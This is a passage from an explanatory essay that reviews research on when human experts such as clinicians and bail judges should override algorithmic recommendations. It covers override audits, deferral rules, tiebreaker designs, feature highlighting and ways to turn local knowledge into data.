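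### Right and wrong overrides in seven clinical studies

A person and a model show complementarity, or synergy, when they do better together than either does alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out when this happens.

If the person always keeps an answer that she and the model agree on, the pair beats the model alone only if her right overrides outnumber her wrong ones (45 against 15 in the invented example). The pair beats the person alone only if she defers to the model correctly more often than wrongly (135 against 55). If the model is more accurate than the person, a pair that beats the model also beats the person.

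This only involves counting mistakes, so it holds however the person or the model reasons. But it gives every mistake the same weight and requires someone to know the right answers. A hospital can use it to check whether its doctors' past overrides helped, but not to decide which output a doctor should override today.

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then made a final decision. In the table, an override means that a clinician kept a first answer that the AI had contradicted:

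| Study | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 202 | 238 | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart tracings | 71 | 102 | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 45 | 9 | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 410 | 649 | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 336 | 350 | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 494 | 345 | 83% | 80% | 84% |
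| Endoscopy, bowel lesions | 954 | 251 | 77% | 73% | 80% |

In three of the seven studies, clinicians and AI together did better than either alone, and in each of those three the clinicians alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues describe the other four as a "dominance trap", in which a high-performing AI makes people less willing to correct it.

The counts suggest a different explanation. In those four studies, clinicians who started with the right answer kept it against wrong advice 85% to 91% of the time, so they were usually still willing to disagree with the AI. But when they started with the wrong answer and the AI correctly disagreed, they still kept their own answer 59% to 84% of the time, and they would have done better to accept the AI's answer more often.

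Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may differ from those of a real one. The other two used real systems, on spinal X-rays and bowel lesions, and both found that people and the AI together did better than either alone. The 9-point gain in the spinal study is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it rests on only 12 images.

### The wider record

The largest synthesis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It similarly found that, on average, people working with AI did significantly worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

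Martech Zone, a marketing site, gives the average gap as 0.23 standard deviations, which is fairly small. People with AI usually did better than people without it, as Design Meets AI's *The Human-AI Collaboration Paradox* reports. Martech Zone wrongly claims that people and AI together did worse than either alone.

The average combines different results for different kinds of tasks. MIT Sloan lists creating content and tasks that people do better than the AI as promising for human-AI combinations. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, points to worse performance when people were given the final decision on tasks that the AI does better. Campagner's seven studies fit this pattern, although some of them may be among the 106.

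These results are a reason to test people and models separately before deciding which should have the final say. A hospital that hasn't done so doesn't know which is better. Experiments may also understate what people add in practice, because a participant given only the same information as the AI has no local knowledge to contribute. But the newest experiments in the synthesis are more than three years old, and models have improved a great deal since then, so human overrides probably now do harm in more tasks.

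### Bail judges who override an algorithm

The best evidence on overrides outside the laboratory comes from American courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of failing to appear in court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges often overrode its recommendations.

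A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends will see more misconduct even if she picks them well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of those commit misconduct. If the figure would have been 16% among the 80% with the lowest risk scores, her choices made the outcome worse. (These figures are invented.)

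Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Cases reached the judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from how similar defendants behaved after lenient judges released them. The result depends on those estimates, but several estimation methods gave similar answers.

Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

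The successful judges would have been hard to pick out in advance. Their politics and years of experience were similar to those of the other judges, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. The one notable difference was that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

The more successful judges seem to have done better because they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to race and other demographic factors. The less successful judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more unconnected, low-risk defendants.

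Other research that Angelova and colleagues cite mostly counts against overrides. Managers who often overrode a hiring test hired worse employees, and most departures from guidelines on treating atrial fibrillation had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, possibly because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

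A court or hospital could try to give more discretion to people whose past overrides have usually been right. It would need many cases with known outcomes for each person, since a few lucky overrides can make anyone look skilled.

### Testing whether experts know something extra

Experts can have useful information even if their decisions are worse than a model's. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for such information and applied it to 3,617 patients who arrived at three emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. The standard risk score uses nine facts, including blood pressure and pulse. It leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make severe bleeding worse, but a doctor can ask about them.

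The test pairs patients who are identical on all nine facts and swaps the doctors' decisions about them. Suppose a doctor admitted one patient, who then needed urgent treatment, and sent home another, who recovered. Swapping those decisions would make both wrong. If doctors knew nothing relevant beyond the nine facts, swaps should improve the decisions about as often as they worsen them.

Among 1,000 such pairs, swapping hurt in 42 and helped in 2. In the rest it made no difference, because the two decisions or the two outcomes were the same. That is like getting 42 heads in 44 coin tosses, so the doctors almost certainly knew something that was not reflected in the score.

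Even so, only 55% of the doctors' decisions were right, compared with 79% for a rule that admitted everyone who scored above 7. The doctors were cautious. For every 1,000 patients, they sent home about 4 who needed hospital care. The rule would have sent home about 113, but it would have avoided about 350 needless admissions. The doctors' policy was better if sending home a patient who needed care was more than about three times as bad as a needless admission, which it surely was. A rule with a much lower cut-off, admitting everyone who scored above 1, came close to the doctors on both kinds of error.

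One weakness is that admission can affect the outcome. A patient in hospital may get treatment for bleeding that would have stopped on its own at home, which makes the decision to admit look right. The researchers argue that this problem is limited because they could see who was readmitted and a separate specialist decided on treatment. In a follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes among patients with the same score, for most values of the score. Neither result is evidence about other scores.

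Exact matches are rare with complicated data such as X-rays. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look instead for groups of cases that the available models can't tell apart. A group S counts as indistinguishable, within a tolerance α, if every model f satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

where X is the model's input and Y is the true outcome. Within such a group, the models' answers have almost no relation to the outcome, so any relation between an expert's answers and the outcome is new information.

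One study tested eight models and three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays. All eight models flagged 148 patients (29.6%) as having a partly or fully collapsed lung. The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had one and 42 did not. The three radiologists correctly cleared 18, 20 and 8 of those 42 patients, respectively.

Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every model on this group, based on a measure of correlation that gives a score of zero to a model whose answer never varies. But the radiologists missed 17, 29 and 7 of the 106 collapsed lungs. In total, they got 107, 97 and 107 patients right, while the models got 106. Although the radiologists had information that the models lacked, letting them override the models here would leave accuracy about the same or reduce it, and it would do harm if a missed finding is worse than a false alarm.

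Both tests work only if the future resembles the past, so a hospital can't use them to predict what will happen after it buys a new scanner. They also need hundreds of cases with known outcomes, so they can't be used for a rare event such as a collapsed bridge.

### When a better model should decide alone

Even when a person has information that a model lacks, the model can improve to the point where involving her makes the result worse. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) calculate where that point lies for someone with correlation neglect, a form of double counting. Radiologists who were shown CheXpert's predictions seem to have made this error.

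One model treats the evidence as many small clues about an unknown quantity, such as how ill a patient is. The person and the AI each have some of the clues, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The strength of each source is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. The person's precision is τ_H, the AI's is τ_A, and the precision of a guess made before seeing any evidence is τ_0.

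If the person treats the AI's answer as independent of her own, her average squared error is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

The second term is the penalty for overlap. With no overlap, it disappears.

Suppose τ_0 and τ_H are both 1 and the overlap is 60%. The average squared errors are then as follows, with lower numbers being better:

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person who double counts | Person who allows for the overlap |
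|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

A person who double counts the overlap does slightly worse with a weak AI, but better with one as good as she is. Once the AI's precision passes about 1.2, the AI does better alone. A person who allowed for the overlap would always improve the result, though the benefit in the last row is tiny.

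The amount of overlap matters as much as the AI's strength. Below 50%, even a weak AI helps. Above a second limit, 75% in this example, a person who double counts should never work with the AI, and whichever is more precise should decide alone.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, but this is not certain. In this example, the AI's precision would have to reach about 3.1 with an overlap of 20%, and with no overlap, no level of precision would be enough. An AI may never reach the required precision if too few of the relevant facts enter its data.

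The model also excludes the cases where an override matters most, because it requires that no single clue dominate the rest, as a broken leg or a missing bridge does. It assumes that the person gives the AI as much weight as its precision deserves, whereas the radiologists appear to have given it much less. It also assumes that the overlap stays fixed as the AI improves, which would not hold if a hospital gave an X-ray model the patient's notes. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real settings to future work, so a hospital can't yet look up which side of the threshold it is on.

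### Consent, accountability and fairness

All of these calculations treat a decision as a prediction that is either right or wrong, but many decisions also depend on what the person wants. A driver who takes the coast road for the view has made no mistake, even if the app's route is faster. A patient may refuse an operation that a model correctly predicts would help him. In such cases the output can inform the choice, but its accuracy is not a reason to override the person.

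A tool can help someone even when it ranks the options differently from them. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who likes route 1 best, then route 2, then route 3, but confuses the first two 10% of the time. If an app offers her only routes 1 and 3, she always picks her favourite. The app has to include route 1, because offering her only routes 2 and 3 would leave her worse off than choosing by herself.

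Consent is a weaker argument for overriding when other people bear the consequences. The villagers on the U163 never agreed to the traffic, whether the drivers chose the lane themselves or followed an app.

Another objection is that someone must be held accountable for a bad decision, and a model can't be. Alur and colleagues accept this and warn against treating their tests as recommendations to automate. But leaving the final decision to a person doesn't guarantee accountability. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. One explanation that fits the results is that judges felt safer being lenient when they could blame the algorithm if something went wrong.

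Public pressure doesn't reliably fix this. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the judges faced re-election. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. Holding the organisation responsible as well is more promising, since it chooses the tool, sets the threshold and decides whether staff have time to check.

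Fairness can be a reason to override the output or to follow it. Following the care-management score meant passing over sicker Black patients, but human discretion can also create unfairness that the model did not. Albright found that judges differed in how closely they followed lenient recommendations, and that the recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. In the study of bail overrides, the 10% of judges who outperformed the algorithm were both fairer and more accurate, so fairness and accuracy need not conflict. An organisation can check its own records for unfair overrides by comparing how often staff override the same score for different groups.

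## Ways of combining model output with human knowledge

Most of the tools described so far show a person an output and leave her to follow or override it. This works only if she can tell when the output is wrong, which most of the bail judges and many of the radiologists could not do. Researchers have proposed several other ways to divide the work:

| Method | What the person supplies | What the model supplies | Who decides |
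|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral | A judgement on some cases | An answer, and a score for choosing who handles the case | The model or the person, by a fixed rule |
| Independent judgement | An answer given without seeing the output | Its own answer | Both if they agree, a second person if not |
| Highlighting | A judgement | A few facts from the record | The person |
| Narrowed options | A choice | A shortlist | The person, within the shortlist |
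| Human knowledge as data | Facts, reasons or estimates | An output that takes them into account | Usually the person |

### Deferral

A deferral rule sends each case to whichever of the two has the lower expected loss. Case x goes to the person if

L_P(x) + c < L_M(x)

where L_P and L_M are the average losses from the person's and the model's mistakes on cases like x, and c is the cost of her time.

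Suppose a hospital has 1,000 past scans for which it knows the right answer. It groups them by the AI's score, from 0 (certainly healthy) to 1 (certainly ill), and counts the mistakes (the figures are invented):

| AI's score | Scans | AI's mistakes | Radiologist's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 700 | 7 | 21 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 200 | 64 | 24 |
| Above 0.9 | 100 | 5 | 10 |

The AI alone makes 76 mistakes and the radiologist alone makes 55. If she reads only the 200 scans in the middle and the AI decides the rest, the total falls to 36. Compared with using the AI alone, her reading prevents 40 mistakes, or one for every five scans she reads, so it is worth paying for unless five readings cost more than a mistake.

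The best-known system of this kind is CoDoC, which researchers at Google and DeepMind published in 2023. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain that for each past case it needs the AI's score, the clinician's reading and the confirmed diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. It doesn't need the images or access to the AI's inner workings, so a hospital could add CoDoC to an AI product it has bought.

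Illness is rare, which makes the cut-offs hard to choose. The researchers fitted the rule to a subset of the British mammography data with only 243 cancers among 12,169 cases. With so few cancers, many different cut-offs look equally good, some of them by luck. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates of how the AI's and the clinicians' accuracy varies with the score before it sets the cut-offs.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, a preprint by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), reports a test of CoDoC on past scans from 25,856 British women. CoDoC sent unclear scans to double reading and let the AI decide the others. Ordinary double reading had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%, counting every cancer confirmed by biopsy within 39 months. CoDoC had a sensitivity of 68.3% and a specificity of 96.9%, with about two-thirds fewer human readings.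 The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but these specificities imply about 21%.

In a test with five commercial AI systems that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays, CoDoC reduced false positives for three. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no rule based on the AI's score could have significantly improved results for the other two. A score can guide deferral to clinicians only if it separates the cases where clinicians do better from those where the AI does.

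All of these tests used historical records. The clinicians had read the scans as part of a normal mix, whereas under CoDoC they would see mostly unclear ones, and nobody knows how that would affect their accuracy.

Under the rule, no radiologist opens a scan with a very low score, so none can notice a broken-leg case. A clinic could let any staff member who learns of a decisive fact, such as a lump, send the case to a radiologist whatever the score.

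Ordinary deferral sends each case to either the AI or a human. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) added a third option, a radiologist who sees the AI's output. Agarwal and colleagues had already considered the same three options, and the paper used the 324 chest X-rays from their experiment. The AI, the radiologists, and the radiologists with AI were each right about 92% of the time. Ordinary deferral did no better, at 92.0%, but deferral with the third option reached 97.5%, with radiologists handling 38% of cases.

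This gain is surprisingly large. It seems to come from learning which findings radiologists judge better with AI, rather than from picking out difficult patients, because a rule that used only the name of the finding, and nothing about the patient's image, did as well as any other. Sun and colleagues also pooled the radiologists' answers into those of a single hypothetical reader, who may behave quite differently from the radiologist on duty. They repeated the test on two larger sets of X-rays, but had to simulate the AI-assisted readings.

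Deferral can also leave most of the work to people, if they are better informed than the software. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025), 800 people assigned patients to appointments in a fictional hospital. In each task, software first assigned some of the 20 patients using deliberately inaccurate estimates of who would turn up. A participant then had two minutes to assign the rest using better estimates.

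On average, the best results came when the software assigned only two patients and left 18 to the participant. With more than 18, participants probably had too much to do in two minutes. The most successful 40% of participants did best with no help, while a middle group did best with 15 patients. The local knowledge in this experiment was easy to use, because participants saw it as a shade of green on the screen and could trust it completely, whereas a doctor has to work out for herself how much a neighbour's news matters.

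### Independent judgement and a tiebreaker

In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI assess each case separately, so the first person can't give too much weight to the AI's output. If their answers match, that answer stands. Otherwise, a second person breaks the tie.

Let p_H be the chance that a person is right and p_A the chance that the AI is right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the tree's accuracy is

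p_H × p_A + p_H × (1 − p_A) × p_H + (1 − p_H) × p_A × p_H

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the tiebreaker agrees with that one. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI 85%, the tree is right 91% of the time and needs a tiebreaker in 29% of cases.

In practice, mistakes are correlated, because a misleading case tends to mislead everyone. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied the method to ten existing datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. When the first person and the AI disagreed, the tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where the AI was right, but against it in only 47% of the cases where the AI was wrong. At these rates, the tree in the example is right 86% of the time.

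That is still better than showing people the AI's answer as advice. People who had made a mistake and then saw the AI's correct answer switched to it only 34% of the time, while those who were right kept their answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. In the same example, these rates give an accuracy of 83%, which is lower than the AI's accuracy alone.

Across the ten datasets, which contain over 41,000 human decisions, the tree was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people with AI advice. It did about 10 points better than they did when the AI was right and 12 points worse when the AI was wrong. If those two differences stayed the same, the AI would have to be right more than about 53% of the time for the tree to be more accurate than people overall. The AIs in the data were right 77% of the time.

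The tree's accuracy depends on the tiebreaker's skill. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time, close to chance, and the AI was right 87% of the time. On that task, the tree did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations. Berger and colleagues also found that pairing someone with a weak tiebreaker gave worse results than showing that person the AI's advice, while a strong tiebreaker added 6 to 17 points. A hospital would therefore do best to reserve its most experienced doctors for disputed cases.

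The comparison somewhat favors the tree, which used a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the advised person worked alone. A second advised person might have helped too. The extra work of involving a second person can also cancel out the savings. In the meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Roy, Sossavi and Molière warn that replacing the second radiologist with an algorithm may only move the work to the people who settle disagreements.

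The people in these datasets didn't know they were breaking a tie, because the researchers recombined answers that people had given separately. In a live system, the tiebreaker would know that the case was disputed and might try to guess which answer came from the AI. The tiebreaker also needs the first person's facts. Suppose the diabetic man's doctor keeps him in hospital because his wife has died. If a colleague who hasn't heard the news sides with the decision tree, the doctor will be overruled even though only she had the relevant information. She should tell the colleague about the death without sharing her conclusion.

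### Highlighting facts instead of giving a verdict

A tool can also help without giving an answer. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study an algorithm that picks a few facts from a long record and shows them to a person, who then decides. She can check each fact against the record. She can also tell whether she has already considered it, which is hard to do with a risk score.

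Showing a doctor an additional fact can make her estimate worse. Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of readmission at 30%. The record shows three earlier admissions, which would raise the doctor's estimate by 20 points, and excellent care at home, which would lower it by 20. Seeing both facts would leave her estimate at 30%, but seeing only one would move it to 50% or 10%. A tool with room for only one of these facts should therefore show neither.

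The best choice of facts for a tool to show also depends on how the reader interprets that choice. Suppose a tool always shows the potassium level when it is abnormal. If the level doesn't appear, a reader whom Guo and Spiess call sophisticated concludes that it is normal, while a naive reader doesn't think about why it is missing and assumes an average value.

In principle, a tool could convey a lot to sophisticated readers through its choice of what to show. If it showed a patient's height when the risk is high and his shoe size when it is low, readers who knew the code could tell which was the case, but naive readers would learn nothing useful. Guo and Spiess prove that the ideal design for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones, and that finding it can take an impractical amount of computation. They recommend designing for naive readers.

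They tried this in a simulation with about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis. Choosing up to ten facts to suit each home cut the simulated reader's error by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. The error was also lower than when the reader saw all 43 facts other than the price. But the algorithm apparently knew the price when it chose the facts. A hospital's tool would have to choose them without knowing whether the patient will come back, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

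No one has yet tested the method with people, and there is reason to expect problems, because it leaves the person to combine the facts, which formulas usually do better. The method makes most sense where the person has important facts of their own to add.

### Narrowing the options

Some tools remove the worst options and let the person choose among the rest. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,600 people in a game about a forest fire. On each turn, an AI rated the burning squares from 0 to 1, and the player chose one to put out from those with ratings close to the best.

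If the AI rates five options at 1.00, 0.95, 0.91, 0.60 and 0, a margin of 0.10 lets the player choose any of the first three, apart from a small random adjustment. A margin of 0 allows only the AI's top-rated option, and a margin of 1 allows any option. Since these two settings reproduce the AI alone and the person alone, the best margin can't do worse on average than either.

Players did best with a margin of about 0.1. Measured by how much of the forest caught fire, they did about 30% better than players with a free choice and 2.3% better than the AI alone. The researchers tried 45 margins, and the best of so many will usually look better than it really is. The lead over the AI was also statistically significant when they pooled margins from 0.08 to 0.12, so it probably isn't all luck. However, these results come from one simple game.

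Having people choose from a model's shortlist fails when the right option isn't on it. A driver who must choose among three routes that all cross a missing bridge is worse off than one with a single recommendation she can ignore. A shortlist should therefore let her reject every option, but ideally require her to state the fact that rules them all out, because a list that is too easy to reject becomes ordinary advice.

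### Turning local knowledge into data

None of these methods gives the model a fact that it lacked. The simplest way to do that is to ask people why they override it, and to record their answers in a form that software can use:

| Reason for the override | What the organisation can do |
|---|---|
| The pharmacy opens at ten | Add the opening hours to the planner |
| The lane is too narrow for lorries | Check, then add a width limit |
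| The patient's wife gave him his insulin, and she has died | Add a question about who helps with medicines |
| The customer is out today | Use it today, then delete it |
| The driver prefers a different order | Count it, but leave the plan alone |

A driver who overrides a route and must pick a reason from a menu may pick the first one listed. The menu should therefore include "no specific fact", so that the system doesn't record a hunch as, for example, a locked gate. Facts also go out of date. If nobody removes a temporary closure from the records, the system will keep diverting drivers after the road reopens.

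Local knowledge that doesn't fit a menu can enter as an estimate. The doctor writes down her own probability before she sees the model's, and a formula combines the two:

ln(combined odds) = w_M × ln(model's odds) + w_D × ln(doctor's odds)

The hospital estimates the weights from past cases, so they account for the overlap between the two sources and the doctor no longer has to. With weights of 0.7 for the model and 0.4 for the doctor, a model estimate of 20% and a doctor's estimate of 50% combine to about 27%. In the chest X-ray experiment, combining the two by formula did better than the AI alone.

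A formula like this works well for ordinary opinions but gives too little weight to decisive facts. If the doctor has seen such a fact and estimates 99%, the same weights give only about 70%, so she needs a separate way to override the result. Her estimates will also become less useful if she learns that a high number gets her patient a bed.

A planning algorithm can also learn to predict when people will depart from its instructions. In 2022, Jiankun Sun and colleagues described a field experiment in the warehouses of Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer. Software assigned a box to each order, but workers sometimes switched to a larger one. Some had information about the items that the software lacked, while others found the tight packing too difficult. The researchers built a model to predict which orders would lead to a switch, and assigned those orders a larger box from the start.

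Researchers randomly assigned orders to the old or the new software. Workers switched boxes less often on the orders that the new software had adjusted, and packed those orders faster. The time saved is better evidence that the adjustments helped than the drop in switching, which was expected because the software was already making the change that workers wanted.

This resembles the trial that researchers proposed for delivery routes but did not run. Like copying drivers' routes, it can preserve bad habits as well as good reasons. A larger box also uses more cardboard and takes up more room in the van.

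### Who should answer first

A person can give her own answer before or after she sees the model's. If she goes first, the model's output can't influence her initial judgement, but she may defend that judgement too stubbornly. People in the ten datasets adopted correct advice at a low rate, which suggests that this is a real problem. In the skin disease experiments by Xu and colleagues, final accuracy was about the same in either order.

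Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, propose a method in which the user first lists the answers she thinks possible, and the AI then adds or removes some. The user sets limits on how often the AI may remove the right answer when she had listed it, and how often it may fail to add the right answer when she hadn't.

Suppose a doctor's list of possible diagnoses includes the right one for 80 out of 100 patients. If the AI may remove the right diagnosis from at most 5% of those 80 lists, it loses at most 4. If it must add the right diagnosis to at least 60% of the other 20 lists, it recovers at least 12. The final lists then include the right diagnosis for at least 88 patients.

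A list of every known disease would meet both limits, so the method is also designed to keep the list short. The simplest version does this by setting two standards of evidence, one for diagnoses the doctor named and another for those she did not. It adjusts the standards as the right answers come in, so it is unsuitable where nobody ever learns them.

The researchers tested the method with language models playing the doctors and with people solving picture puzzles, but neither test involved real patients. The method kept errors close to the chosen limits, and changing the limits changed people's accuracy in the expected direction.

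If giving her own answer before seeing the model's adds two minutes to each case, a doctor who sees 30 patients a day spends an extra hour on it. If it also prevents one mistake in every 100 cases, each mistake prevented takes 200 minutes of her time. That would be well worth it to avoid a missed cancer, but far too long to spend on getting three parcels in the right order. No one has good figures for the benefit, so a hospital could start by asking doctors to answer first in a random sample of cases.

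### Auditing overrides

An organisation can also use those first answers to check whether overrides help. For every case, it should record the output, the person's first answer if she gave one, her decision and her reason for any override. It should do this even when she follows the output, because reviewing only the overrides would miss every commission error.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, recommend that trials also record the software's output when staff don't see it. Researchers can then compare what staff decided on their own with what the software would have recommended.

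The next step is to find out what happened to the people in both groups, but some outcomes will be missing. Suppose a score recommends admitting 200 patients and doctors send them home. Hospital records show that 40 came back seriously ill. The other 160 may have recovered or gone elsewhere. The hospital phones a random 40 of those 160 and learns that 6 became seriously ill. Each patient phoned represents four, so about 24 of the 160 became seriously ill. That brings the total to about 64 of 200, or 32%, compared with 20% from hospital records alone. Staff should keep trying the people who don't answer, since they may be the sickest.

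A phone call can't show what would have happened under the other decision. If a doctor admits someone whom the score would have sent home, treatment may prevent the illness that would have shown that she was right. Where patients are assigned to doctors more or less at random, the hospital can compare cautious doctors with less cautious ones, as the researchers did with bail judges. A delivery company can more simply have randomly chosen drivers follow the planned route. A hospital could assign decisions at random only where its doctors considered either choice acceptable.

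People's behaviour also changes as they get used to a tool. In a review of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 had dealt with this. They propose randomly assigning people to have the tool throughout, never have it, start at different times or stop at different times. Six months into such a trial, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

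| Doctors | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never had the tool | 70% |
| Are using it for the first time | 78% |
| Have used it for six months | 75% |
| Have just lost it after six months | 66% |

The tool helps by 8 points at first and by 5 points once doctors are used to it. When they have to work without it, they do 4 points worse (last row). An ordinary comparison of doctors with and without the tool would miss this loss.

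An audit of overrides will rarely have enough cases to judge individuals. If 60 of a doctor's 100 overrides were right, her true rate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Grouping overrides by reason instead of by person gives larger samples and more useful results. If doctors are usually right to override the model when a patient has lost his carer, the loss of a carer should become an input to the model. Doctors also need to know which reasons usually lead to wrong overrides, such as, perhaps, that a patient "looks frail".
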